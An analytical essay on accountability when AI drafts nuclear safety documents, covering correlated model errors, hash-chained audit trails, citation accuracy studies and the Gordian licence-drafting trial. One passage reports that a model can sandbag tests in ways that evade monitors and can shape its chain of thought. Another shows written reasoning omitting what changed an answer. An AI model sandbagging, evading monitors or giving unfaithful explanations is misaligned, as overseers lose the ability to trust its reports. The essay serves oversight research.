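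Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a gap to compensate for. On his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but the child's family can rightly demand that he explain what happened, and he would wrong them by dismissing it. If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, several groups may have contributed to the death and had a duty to prevent it, including the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, designers of the driver's display and the user. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many answerable people.

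This is a good objection to the idea that nobody is responsible, but it does little to help an inspector. When a harm was plainly beyond someone's control, Kiener thinks a short answer can be enough, such as "I did my best, but I failed". An inspector could get that answer from the engineer who approved the tank entry, the manager who bought the tool and the vendor's testers, and still not know why the entry read 12 bar. Kiener's view does suggest a better remedy, settling in advance who must answer for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar approach by Ladd and Gotterbarn, who understand responsibility less as blame than as the duties that come with people's roles and relationships.

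Matthias's argument also applies less well to drafting tools than to lifts. He dismisses having a human expert verify the machine's work because, in his example of automated cancer diagnosis, the machine is meant for places that have no expert. A nuclear plant has experts and can require one to check each draft. The responsibility gap is likely to be wider where AI acts on equipment directly.

Another difficulty is that the higher standard includes parity, so a plant cannot make up for a missing responsible person with a better log. A plant that doesn't restore everything the change took away fails both standards, and one that does has nothing left to compensate for. I think the argument works only as a case for a safety margin. It is easy to confirm that a form still has a signature, but hard to confirm that the signatory understands the tank as well as the engineer who used to calculate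 its limits. When nobody can be sure of that understanding, a clear improvement elsewhere gives the forum another chance to catch what the signatory missed.

### One mistake at fifty sites

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fifty plants have the same kind of tank and each must record the tank's operating limit. In the manual process, fifty engineers do this separately, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting it wrong. In the AI-assisted process, all fifty plants use one model, which has a 1% chance of getting the limit wrong, and any error affects every plant.

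| | Fifty independent engineers | One model at fifty plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong entries | 50 × 0.02 = 1 | 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one wrong entry | About 64% | 1% |
| Chance of more than five | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all fifty are wrong | About 1 in 10⁸⁵ | 1% |

The model is better by most ordinary measures. It makes half as many errors as the engineers on average, and 99 times out of 100 it makes none. But the engineers will almost never get more than a handful of entries wrong, while the model has a 1% chance of getting all fifty wrong.

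How much this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If fifty errors are exactly fifty times as bad as one, the model halves the expected harm. But they could be much worse than that, since a power grid can cover the sudden loss of one plant but not of fifty. Suppose harm is proportional to X², where X is the number of wrong entries. For the engineers, the average value of X² is the variance of X plus the square of its mean, or 0.98 + 1 = 1.98. For the model it is 0.01 × 50² = 25. On this assumption, the expected harm from the model is more than twelve times that from the engineers, even though its error rate is half theirs.

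The argument so far is about safety, but it also bears on accountability because repeated errors are harder to find. If fifty engineers work separately and one enters 12 bar where the others enter 9, anyone who compares the entries will notice. If the model makes the same mistake for all fifty plants, the entries agree, which may even reassure people. Two independent engineers who are each wrong 2% of the time are both wrong only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), but if the model always repeats its mistakes, asking it twice leaves its error rate at 1%.

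One advantage of shared errors is that someone is more likely to notice them. Suppose the staff at any plant with a wrong entry have a 10% chance of noticing it within a year. A single engineer's mistake at one plant then has a 90% chance of lasting the year. If all fifty plants have the mistake, the chance that none of them notices is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so somebody will almost certainly find it. On average, though, only five plants will. The other forty-five will go on using the wrong limit unless the plants that noticed report it to someone who knows where else the model wrote that entry. Manual processes have less need for a record of where each entry was made. This is a specific reason to require an automated process to keep such a record across all sites and to correct errors better than the manual process did.

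The obvious objection is that engineers aren't independent. They learn from the same textbooks and copy from the same vendor drawings, and the 737 MAX shows that a whole fleet can share a design fault without any language model. The size of the effect depends on how often errors occur together. If n plants each have an error rate p, and the errors at any two plants have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), then

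variance of X = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the engineers' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, their variance rises from 0.98 to about 5.8. The model's variance would exceed that only if its own errors had a correlation above about 0.22. The model might well stay below this level if it reads fifty differently worded documents, but probably not if it reads a single shared template. An operator would have to measure the correlation, which requires comparable records from many sites.

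### A double standard?

The argument for requiring automation only to match the manual process starts from doubts about how people make decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that we hold machines to a standard of openness that human decision-makers have never met. People often decide on hunches and first impressions, then invent reasons without realising it. Zerilli and colleagues quote one researcher's claim that loan decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and how much the lender likes the applicant, so a well-dressed applicant does better than a scruffy one. Yet we accept ordinary reasons from lenders, officials and judges without asking how their brains produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for similar reasons from a machine, not an account of its internal workings.

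Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment on introspection in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

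I doubt that this transfers fully to engineering. A second engineer can open the tank calculation and check whether 9 bar follows from it, so it hardly matters how much insight the first has into her own mind. There is no such check for which of two faces is more attractive. The experiment is more relevant to judgements such as whether a safety margin is adequate, where an experienced reviewer may rely on a feeling and write the justification afterwards.

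Zerilli and colleagues' target is also narrower than the higher standard. They favour some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and their objection is to explanations that are more technical than people need. Nothing in it counts against a log of which model version drafted which entry, or a faster way to correct fifty copies of a mistake. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that ordinary reasons may not be available for some systems. A network that recognises dogs may combine the colours of hundreds of pixels into features that match no human concept, and an explanation in terms of what it "believes" about dogs would be guesswork. A forum would then have to rely on how people designed the network. (Whether a language model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer is a related problem.)

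The objection about delay is harder to answer. In a 2018 report cited by Zerilli and colleagues, a House of Lords committee said that regulators in some fields must be able to require more transparent AI, even if that means losing some accuracy. The committee accepted that this might also mean delaying systems such as deep neural networks for particular uses. If those systems are safer than people, the delay does harm. Suppose that the fifty plants rewrite their entries every year, and a regulator holds back the model for two years until its logs improve. On average, the engineers would make two errors in that time and the model would make one. But the delay also avoids a roughly 2% chance that all fifty plants go wrong together. The regulator could instead let five plants use the model while the vendor improves the logs. That would give up most of the expected benefit but limit the worst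 case to five plants.

Peters accepts the experiment but not the conclusion that people are as opaque as machines. He argues that when people give reasons, they also commit themselves to acting on them in future. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she ignores experience in the next case, so she tends to follow the reason she gave. In follow-up studies of the face experiment, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen went on to choose it. Software that explains an opaque model's outputs does not change how the model behaves afterwards.

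This reply is ingenious, but it mainly helps a forum with the next decision. After an accident, investigators want to know why someone approved 12 bar last March, and they can't learn that from the engineer's later consistency. Peters also claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent, and he says his argument compares a single person with a single AI system, not combinations of the two. An AI-assisted process is such a combination. An engineer who explains why she accepted a draft commits herself in the way Peters describes, but the model that will write the next draft makes no such commitment.

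Peters also reports a point from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure that fits infrastructure better. Maclure argues that institutions surround human decisions with norms and checks, which can make up for the limits of individual minds. Appendix B provides similar checks for nuclear calculations through independent checkers and auditors. If Maclure is right, the manual process is less opaque than the experiments on individuals suggest, and matching it is a more demanding standard than Zerilli and colleagues imply.

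### What the people at risk could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what would make the justification for a decision good enough for the people affected, whereas both sides of this debate compare the machine with the person it replaces. He considers a bank whose software refuses someone a loan. The bank may point to the software's past success, and the customer may not trust machine learning. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's always do, anyone can block even a fair and accurate system. Binns's solution draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Both the bank's justification and the customer's objections must rest on such principles.

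The residents of San Bruno didn't choose PG&E's assessment method, and most of them probably knew nothing about it. On Binns's view, telling them that a new process was as accountable as the old one would not have been enough, because no reasonable person would have accepted the old one. But someone who lives near a nuclear plant and objects to a well-tested tool would need a reason that others could share, such as that nobody outside the company can check the tool's errors, rather than just her own distrust of computers.

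Binns doesn't think opacity makes justification hopeless. Many systems use simpler models that people can interpret, and sometimes a system's goal matters more than how it reached a particular output. But if an organisation can offer no explanation except that a neural network produced the result, he suggests that we may decide its justification fails by default. This test is absolute, so an AI-assisted process doesn't always have to improve on the manual one. If the manual process already gave people a justification they could accept, an equally good one would pass.

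### When to ask for more

These arguments support the higher standard under five conditions, though not all equally well.

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Shared error, because simultaneous failures can do far more damage than scattered ones. Feasibility also helps, since a cost that looks high for a minor decision may be low beside a ruptured pipeline. |
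| People exposed without their consent | Public reason, because they can ask for a justification that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. |
| Repeated use of one system | Shared error, because a mistake found at one site may exist at all the others. |
| Cheap recording | Feasibility, with inspectability as the reason the records would be useful. |
| Loss of human understanding | Compensation, in its weaker form as a safety margin. |

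Severe harm and lack of consent justify a demanding standard for the manual process too, so they are not enough by themselves to justify a higher one for the automated process. A gas pipeline was just as dangerous, and its neighbours had just as little say, before anyone used AI to inspect it. Automation can change the other three conditions, so at least one of them should be present before a regulator asks more of the new process than of the old one. How dangerous the work is and who bears the risk then help determine how much expense and delay the improvement is worth.

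A model that drafts safety limits for a whole fleet of reactors could easily meet all five conditions. An advisory tool in a single grid control room is less clear-cut. The harm could be severe and the public hasn't consented, but the tool runs in one place, and operators who still work through the options themselves may lose little of their understanding. The main reason to hold it to a higher standard is that recording what it showed them takes little effort, which would justify a better log but probably not a long delay. A tool that drafts one plant's training timetable might be just as easy to record, but so little depends on it that matching the manual standard would be enough.

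## What can a traceable AI workflow record, and what does it leave out?

Logging costs little, but software records only what its designers chose to log. If the plant didn't save the passages that the model read in March, an inspector can't recover them in June.

An *audit trail* records the steps of a process in the order they happened, so that others can check them later. It should let an outsider reconstruct how a result came about. This doesn't require the model to produce the same text again, which it often can't do.

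### From source file to signature

A plant has far more documents than a language model can read for each request, so the drafting software splits them into passages and indexes them for search. For each request, it finds the few passages that match best and gives them to the model, a step called *retrieval*. The model writes a draft from those passages and cites one for each claim. Automatic checks then run on the draft, an engineer edits it, and someone with authority approves it.

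The table lists what the plant would have to store at each step. A *fingerprint* is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even a comma in the file changes the fingerprint.

| Step | What to store | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | A copy of each file, with its document number, revision, date of issue and fingerprint | Which text the tool could have read |
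| Retrieval | The wording of the search, the date of the index, and every passage returned, in order | Whether the model had the right passage and ignored it, or never had it |
| Instructions | The standing instructions and the engineer's request, in full | Whether someone asked for the wrong thing |
| Model | The exact version and the settings that control length and randomness | Which system wrote the draft |
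| Draft | The complete output, with a source passage for each claim | What the model wrote before anyone touched it |
| Automatic checks | Each rule, the data it compared and the result | What "passed" means |
| Human edits | Each change, with its author, time and reason | Which words are a person's |
| Approval | The approver's name and role, the time, and the fingerprint of the approved text | Whether anyone changed the text after the signature |

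Plants should save the passages that the draft doesn't cite as well as the ones it does, because the uncited passages may include the one that would have corrected the draft. The fingerprint in the last row is easy to forget, but without it the log shows only that someone approved a document on a certain day, not which version they saw. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for similar precision when people approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that can do things such as send emails. The approval should cover the exact recipient and attachment, because a general approval could apply to almost any action.

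### The pump and the old revision

Suppose a plant has a calculation of the minimum flow for a cooling-water pump, the rate below which the pump may overheat. Revision 3 of the calculation sets the minimum at 40 cubic metres an hour. On 9 March, after a test at low flow went badly, the plant issues revision 4, which raises the minimum to 55. But the drafting tool still searches an index from 2 March. On 16 March an engineer asks it for an operating instruction, and these entries appear in the log.

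| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| e(1) | 2 March: software rebuilds the index, which includes the pump calculation, revision 3 |
| e(2) | 16 March: search for the pump's minimum flow returns revision 3, page 12 |
| e(3) | 16 March: draft tells operators to keep the flow at 40 or above, citing that page |
| e(4) | 16 March: automatic check finds "40" on the cited page and passes the draft |
| e(5) | 17 March: engineer opens the citation and approves the text without changes |

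Every entry is true, since the citation works, the number is on the page, and the check worked as designed. But operators may now run the pump at 45, which the plant's engineers no longer consider safe.

The error shows up only when someone compares e(2) with the plant's document register, which lists revision 4 as in force since 9 March. The drafting software doesn't write to this register. A better automatic check would have looked up every cited document there just before approval and stopped the draft. Without such a check, the evidence is in the log from the first day, but the error goes unnoticed until somebody reads it.

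The log's level of detail also matters. If e(2) contained only a file name, an investigator might open the file in June, find revision 4 with its figure of 55, and conclude that the model had invented the 40. The plant would then complain to the vendor while the stale index kept supplying revision 3. With the full retrieval record, she can distinguish a stale index from other causes that each need a different repair. The index might have contained both revisions and ranked the older one first, the model might have received both and used the wrong one, or the engineer might have asked for revision 3 by name.

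Engineers working by hand also use superseded revisions by mistake, and a proper list of references would expose the error in the same way. With the AI log, once one mistake is found, the plant can also search for revision 3's fingerprint and list every draft that used the old calculation after 9 March, including those where nobody has noticed anything wrong.

### Chaining the entries

After the pump overheats, someone at the plant might want to change the log to show that the index contained revision 4 all along, which would shift the blame to the model. An *append-only* log lets people add entries but not change or remove them. A common way to make changes detectable is to link the entries with a *hash function*, which is also used to produce fingerprints. It turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and with a good hash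 function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same one.

Let e(i) be the i-th log entry and H the hash function. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where h(0) is an agreed starting value. To verify the log, an inspector recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

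Suppose someone changes e(1) from "revision 3" to "revision 4". The first hash the inspector computes then differs from the stored h(1). The forger could replace the stored h(1) with the new value, but h(2) was computed from the old one, so the second comparison fails. If he replaces h(2) too, the third fails, and so on to h(5). A change to any entry alters its own hash and every later one, because each hash is part of the input to the next.

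The forger can still succeed by recomputing every hash from the changed entry to the end. This is quick and easy for anyone who controls the whole log, since H is public and needs no password. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. If the plant had sent h(5) to an outside party on 17 March, the rewritten chain would end in a value that didn't match that copy. The outside party wouldn't need to see any of the documents.

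*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, works this way. It numbers each entry so that the verifier can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one, and it provides the latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere. Operators can also erase an entry's encrypted contents after a retention period, and the chain will still verify. This helps privacy, but an inspector in thirty years could find that the chain is intact and the pump calculation is gone, so the plant has to keep the documents as well.

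An outside copy also guards against removal of the most recent entries. If someone deletes e(5), the remaining four entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying can rule out truncation only if someone has kept a later hash or other evidence of where the log ended.

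Log size is not much of an obstacle. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach, who arranged log entries in a more efficient structure than a simple chain and needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. The paper also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that already protects billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

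### True entries, and all of them

The hash chain can show that an entry hasn't changed since someone last anchored it, but not whether the entry was true. If the software had written "revision 4" on 2 March while indexing revision 3, the chain would have preserved the false entry.

The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends three emails, each with proper approval. In the other, it sends the same three emails and a fourth that is neither approved nor logged. The two logs are identical, so no rule applied only to the log can determine which history took place. Signatures and outside copies of the hashes don't help, because they are identical too.

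A record by a second writer does help. In an example that Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm's agent log is signed, its chain verifies, and it lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four. The auditor now knows there is a discrepancy to explain, though she can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account.

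Developers of logging tools know about this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal". In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers had five harnesses (the software that runs an agent and writes its log) carry out fourteen tasks. Language models from three vendors and a panel of people then examined the logs. Readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to the logs. In all sixteen agent frameworks in use that the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the log. Zhao reports from the same work that a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them.

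The researchers planted these faults, and their second log recorded what passed between the harness and the model. It might not catch an event elsewhere, such as a failure to rebuild an index. For the pump, the useful second record is the document register. A plant could also have its IT department log every request to the model, so that the drafting software isn't the only source for what it sent and received.

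Zhao counts a record as independent if the team under audit can't alter it, so a register run by another department could qualify. An inspector who distrusts the whole company will find that register less convincing, because the team and the department work for the same employer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs. If the operator runs the log, it may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

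Zhao recommends deciding in advance what would count as proof, and considers a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The software firm Nuclearn's claim that its output is fully traceable would have to be more specific to qualify. A plant might claim, for example, that every figure in the instructions it issued in March came from the revision in force on the day of approval, according to the drafting log and the document register. The pump entry alone is enough to refute this claim. To confirm it, an inspector would need to match every figure to the revision in force and have good evidence that no instruction had bypassed the log. If the register for one week were missing, the verdict for that week would be "undecidable", because the remaining records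 could not justify a pass.

### Citations that don't support the claim

The draft's citation was at least accurate, since revision 3 does give a minimum flow of 40. Language models also cite sources that don't support what they write. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions that required searching the web. Their software extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the page and checked whether the link worked. Another language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

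| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 produced one broken link out of 2,159, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. A reviewer who only checks that a link opens a page on the right topic, such as pumps, would miss most of the unsupported claims.

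More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, the cited sources supported 79% of its claims. At 150 calls, they supported 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% to 58%. For both models, more than 92% of links still worked and more than 92% of sources were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models become worse at matching facts to their sources as they retrieve more documents. A plant that gives its tool more documents to search may therefore get worse citations, even though those documents are more likely to contain the answer.

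The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage was treated as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, and the sources were web pages. A plant's files are fewer and more orderly, so a drafting tool might do much better with them. But if it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a document with 40 cited claims would contain about nine claims that their sources don't support. A plant would have to measure the rate on its own documents to know how its tool performs.

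*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors enter. Research tools often divide the work among agents. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. They ran three leading open-source systems on 20 questions each and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. They checked each sentence against what that agent had received, not against the original web pages, so that an agent wasn't blamed for an error it had inherited.

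Agents that handled one document at a time had the lowest error rates. In the MS-Agent system, 0.9% of the sampled sentences in their summaries contained mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62% for summaries of all the documents from a search and about 71% for the notes that another agent wrote from the search results. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these errors were statements unsupported by its input, and the rest were faulty or missing citations.

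Another language model did the checking, and people who judged 50 of the sentences agreed with it in 76% of cases. The exact rates are therefore rough, but the differences between agents are too large to be explained by scoring errors. Two simple changes, telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of properly supported claims by 5%. This is a good reason for a plant to store what passed between agents as well as the sources and the final draft, because otherwise an investigator could see that a claim is unsupported but not where the support was lost.

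No test of citations will catch a source that the tool never found. Suppose the plant also has a memorandum that requires a higher minimum flow when the cooling water is warm, but uses the phrase "low-flow protection" instead of "minimum flow". The search misses it, and the draft is wrong for hot summer days even though every citation supports its claim. The omission wouldn't lower Onweller and colleagues' scores, which cover only the citations that a report contains. The log can help somewhat because it contains the wording of the search, so a reviewer can try other words, and a copy of the index would show whether the memorandum was there to find. But she has to suspect that something is missing, whereas an engineer who has worked on the pump for years may remember the memorandum.

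### When the model explains itself

Many models produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, before the final answer. This text may not describe what actually produced the answer, so a saved copy is not a reliable record of the reasons for the result.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls such explanations "hallucinated rationales". His example is a system that refuses someone a benefit and cites factors that played no part in the decision, or evidence that isn't in the file. He recommends checking whether an explanation matches how the system behaves in similar cases.

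The test could work like this for the pump, using invented numbers. An investigator gives the model revision 4 and asks for the minimum flow 100 times, and it wrongly answers 40 4 times. She then asks another 100 times, adding that the shift manager remembers the figure as 40, and the model answers 40 in 30 of the runs. The remark is probably responsible for about 26 of those wrong answers. If the model's written reasoning mentions the remark in only 6 of the 30, then at least about 20 explanations leave out what changed the answer. They may still be fluent, cite page numbers and discuss the pump sensibly, so reading them more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem.

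Developments in the newest models make it harder to rely on their written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitorability* is how well someone reading this reasoning can tell what a model is doing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites findings by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and is also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The text may therefore leave out steps that the model no longer needs to write down, and it may be a less natural by-product of the work. The paper also reports OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, can deliberately do badly on tests in ways that escape monitors designed to catch this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a September *Fortune* article headlined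 with outside experts' warning that Astra's novel design could make future agents harder to monitor.

These findings concern what Astra can do and don't measure how often its explanations mislead people in ordinary work. There is also little reason to expect a drafting tool to hide anything about a pump. But a plant that switches to a newer model could get better drafts and a less informative chain of thought, and no one could tell from the log that the chain of thought had become less informative.

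How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. To justify a minimum flow of 55, an engineer needs revision 4, page 12, and can ignore the model's explanation of how it got there. For a claim that a safety margin is adequate, there may be no page that settles it, and the plant still needs a person's reasons for accepting the claim.

### When the model changes

Such experiments are no longer possible once the vendor updates or withdraws the model. Ojewale and colleagues note that vendors may keep patching or retraining a model long after a customer starts using it. Random variation in how models choose words is a smaller problem, because repeated runs can average it out. After an update, though, even a hundred runs may reveal nothing about the model that wrote the draft in March.

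If the plant stored everything in the first table, it can still reconstruct the pump entry, because the log shows the stale index. An error that began inside the model is harder to explain. The investigator can see that the model had revision 4 and wrote 40 anyway, but she can't find out what would have made it write 55. The plant could solve this by running a model on its own computers and archiving it, but that rules out models that vendors offer only as an online service. A cheaper precaution is to test every version on a fixed set of questions with known answers before using it, and to save the results. These would at least show whether the March version tended to confuse revisions.

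Caputo proposes a legal rule along these lines for government agencies. Minor updates would be exempt, but a "material" change to a model would require the agency to update its documentation, give notice and explain the likely effect. Materiality would depend on whether the change alters the results, the factors behind them or how different groups fare, judged against numerical thresholds that the agency sets beforehand. A move to a new model architecture might also count. If an update raised a drafting tool's rate of superseded figures from 1% to 3%, most engineers would call it material. An agency would discover the increase only if the vendor announced the update and the agency tested both versions.

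The vendor may also hold other parts of the record. A plant can save every request it sends and every answer it gets, but the vendor may add its own instructions, filter the output or change the model without changing its name. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its logs could publish signed references to them, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that a certain record exists and hasn't changed, which is useful if a court later orders the vendor to produce it. Until then, the inspector can't read any explanation the record may contain.

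### Records of how the tool got there

An audit trail for one document doesn't explain why the plant trusted the tool. Ojewale and colleagues want a trail that covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its use and any incidents. It would log human decisions alongside technical events. Each approval, waiver of a normal requirement, or formal statement that a test is complete would have an owner, a reason and a defined scope. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to piece together from settings files and email threads which version was running and who had allowed it. With the proposed trail, they could look this up, but they would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not what caused them.

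Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source program to show that this is feasible. It records approvals and technical events in a single hash-chained file. For each request to a model, it keeps hashes of the question and answer, plus an optional short preview. This protects privacy but would be too little for the pump, because a hash can verify a text someone still has but can't recover one the plant has lost. A plant would need to store the passages and drafts in full and link the log to them. The researchers leave the question of whether auditors would use such a trail well to future research.

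American agencies compile an *administrative record*, a file of evidence and reasons, so that courts can review their decisions. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Caputo argues that the traditional file can't capture the reasoning of a modern model, and he proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system that an agency relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would cover the system's role, data, performance, attempts to make it fail, monitoring plans and change log. It would also name the people responsible, list what the vendor refuses to disclose, and describe the explanations available and their known weaknesses.

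In return, if an agency had a good dossier and an independent audit, judges would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". He recognises the objection that agencies already have too much procedure and this would add more. Part of his answer is that one evaluation of a system can serve for thousands of decisions, so the burden per decision falls as the agency uses the system more.

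The saving is real, but an evaluation of the system won't reveal that one draft used the wrong revision. Caputo's standard requires a challenger to identify a specific flaw, and finding this one would take the draft's own audit trail. An evaluation that covered only the model could also miss the stale index, because the model worked correctly. Caputo's dossier is meant to cover the whole system, so it would need to include how often the plant or agency rebuilds its index. Zhao points out that a 2026 draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only datasets and models and leaves entire systems to future work.

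## What happened when AI drafted part of a reactor licence application?

On 26 March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced the trial in which Gordian drafted 208 pages of licensing material in a day. Gordian comes from Everstar, a New York start-up, and runs on Microsoft's cloud. Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part. The trial was a proof of concept, but its promoters and critics have described it in enough detail to apply the five components to a real workflow.

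### From one agency's format to another's

The department can authorise demonstration reactors under its own rules, but a commercial plant needs a licence from the NRC. A developer who has satisfied the department therefore has a safety analysis that is not in the form the NRC requires. Gordian's task was to convert one such analysis into that form.

The main source was a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tool also had a safety analysis for the whole Idaho site and another for microreactor experiments. Experts had written all three. Gordian could also search federal regulations and the NRC's document database. The American Nuclear Society identifies the result as chapter 5 of a licence application, though FedScoop described it as the application itself.

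Gordian retrieves passages and drafts from them with citations, much like the tool in the pump example. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which are instructions for each drafting step. These require a citation for every claim, match the source material to the NRC's requirements, specify what each section must contain, and make the tool check its own work. The department says Gordian also has physics and engineering tools, so its output is "computed and verified, not inferred". That may be true of a pressure calculated from other figures, but it can't be true in the same sense of a decision about whether the pressure belongs under operating ranges or safety limits.

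An expert then evaluated the chapter for accuracy, gaps, consistency, grammar and structure, and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that later revisions correct. This is respectable for a day's work, but it does not show how much correction the chapter needed.

The spokesperson who acknowledged that the tool had trouble with safety limits and operating ranges didn't say how often. If the chapter contained 300 such figures, that description would be accurate whether the tool confused three of them or sixty.

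### One day, plus the review

The department's announcement gives no error rate, comparison with a chapter that people wrote from the same sources, or count of the hours spent on review, though Everstar (2026) refers readers to it for the "full technical details". Everstar says that "expert reviewers" praised the output, but the department mentions one expert. Neither names a reviewer or says whether any reviewer worked for one of the partners.

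Without the review hours, it is unclear how much time the AI saved compared with a team's four to six weeks. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour per page to open the citations and check what each number means. One person would then need 208 hours, or a little over five working weeks, and most or all of the saving in calendar time would disappear. The process might still save labour, since the manual estimate is for a team. At ten minutes per page, the review would take about 35 hours and the saving would be large, but the reviewer would be more likely to miss a limit in the wrong column.

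The department was still developing a scoring rubric for Gordian's performance when it announced the result. It also planned a "reviewing agent" to judge whether documents were ready for the NRC. The Substack essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* points out that this agent is a second AI system. The essay says the arrangement is probably fine, but asks what the agent can remember, which tools it can use, and what happens if its logging fails.

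In nuclear material accounting, if inspectors lose the unbroken record of where material has been, operations pause until someone has re-established controls and reconciled the quantities. A plant could adopt a similar rule for drafting. If a week of logs were missing, nothing drafted that week would go to the NRC until a person had checked it against the sources again. According to the essay, no such protocol is known for the AI tools now in use.

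### What an application is for

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf would object to AI drafting even if Gordian had made no mistakes. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, they argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Engineers have to identify hazards, choose protections, compare designs and work out what could still go wrong, and the application records the understanding they gain by doing so. On this view, an operator who obtains the document without doing that work lacks the understanding it is supposed to record.

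Guerra and Khlaaf wrote before the Gordian trial and were responding to other proposals. In one, a Microsoft presentation, a user shows a model an image from a plant's renewal application and asks for a description. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that anyone who needed this help would be unqualified to work on the application. This criticism of the presentation is fair, but a sales example is weak evidence of how nuclear engineers would use the tool.

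Their argument also requires that writing an application teaches engineers something they wouldn't learn by reviewing a draft. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes between good safety arguments that people produce because they struggled and those they produce despite the struggle. A tool that removes the first kind of struggle also removes the learning, but removing the second kind saves effort and loses little. Licensing surely involves both. An engineer learns little from retyping a table of temperatures, but a good deal from deciding which temperature should shut down the reactor.

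Gordian's task was closer to the retyping, since experts had already done the safety analysis. This is the best reply to Guerra and Khlaaf, but it only partly answers their objection, because someone converting the analysis by hand would have to read it closely and might notice that the analysis itself is wrong. They would also have to decide what each figure means under the NRC's rules, including whether it is a limit or a range, a distinction Gordian had trouble with.

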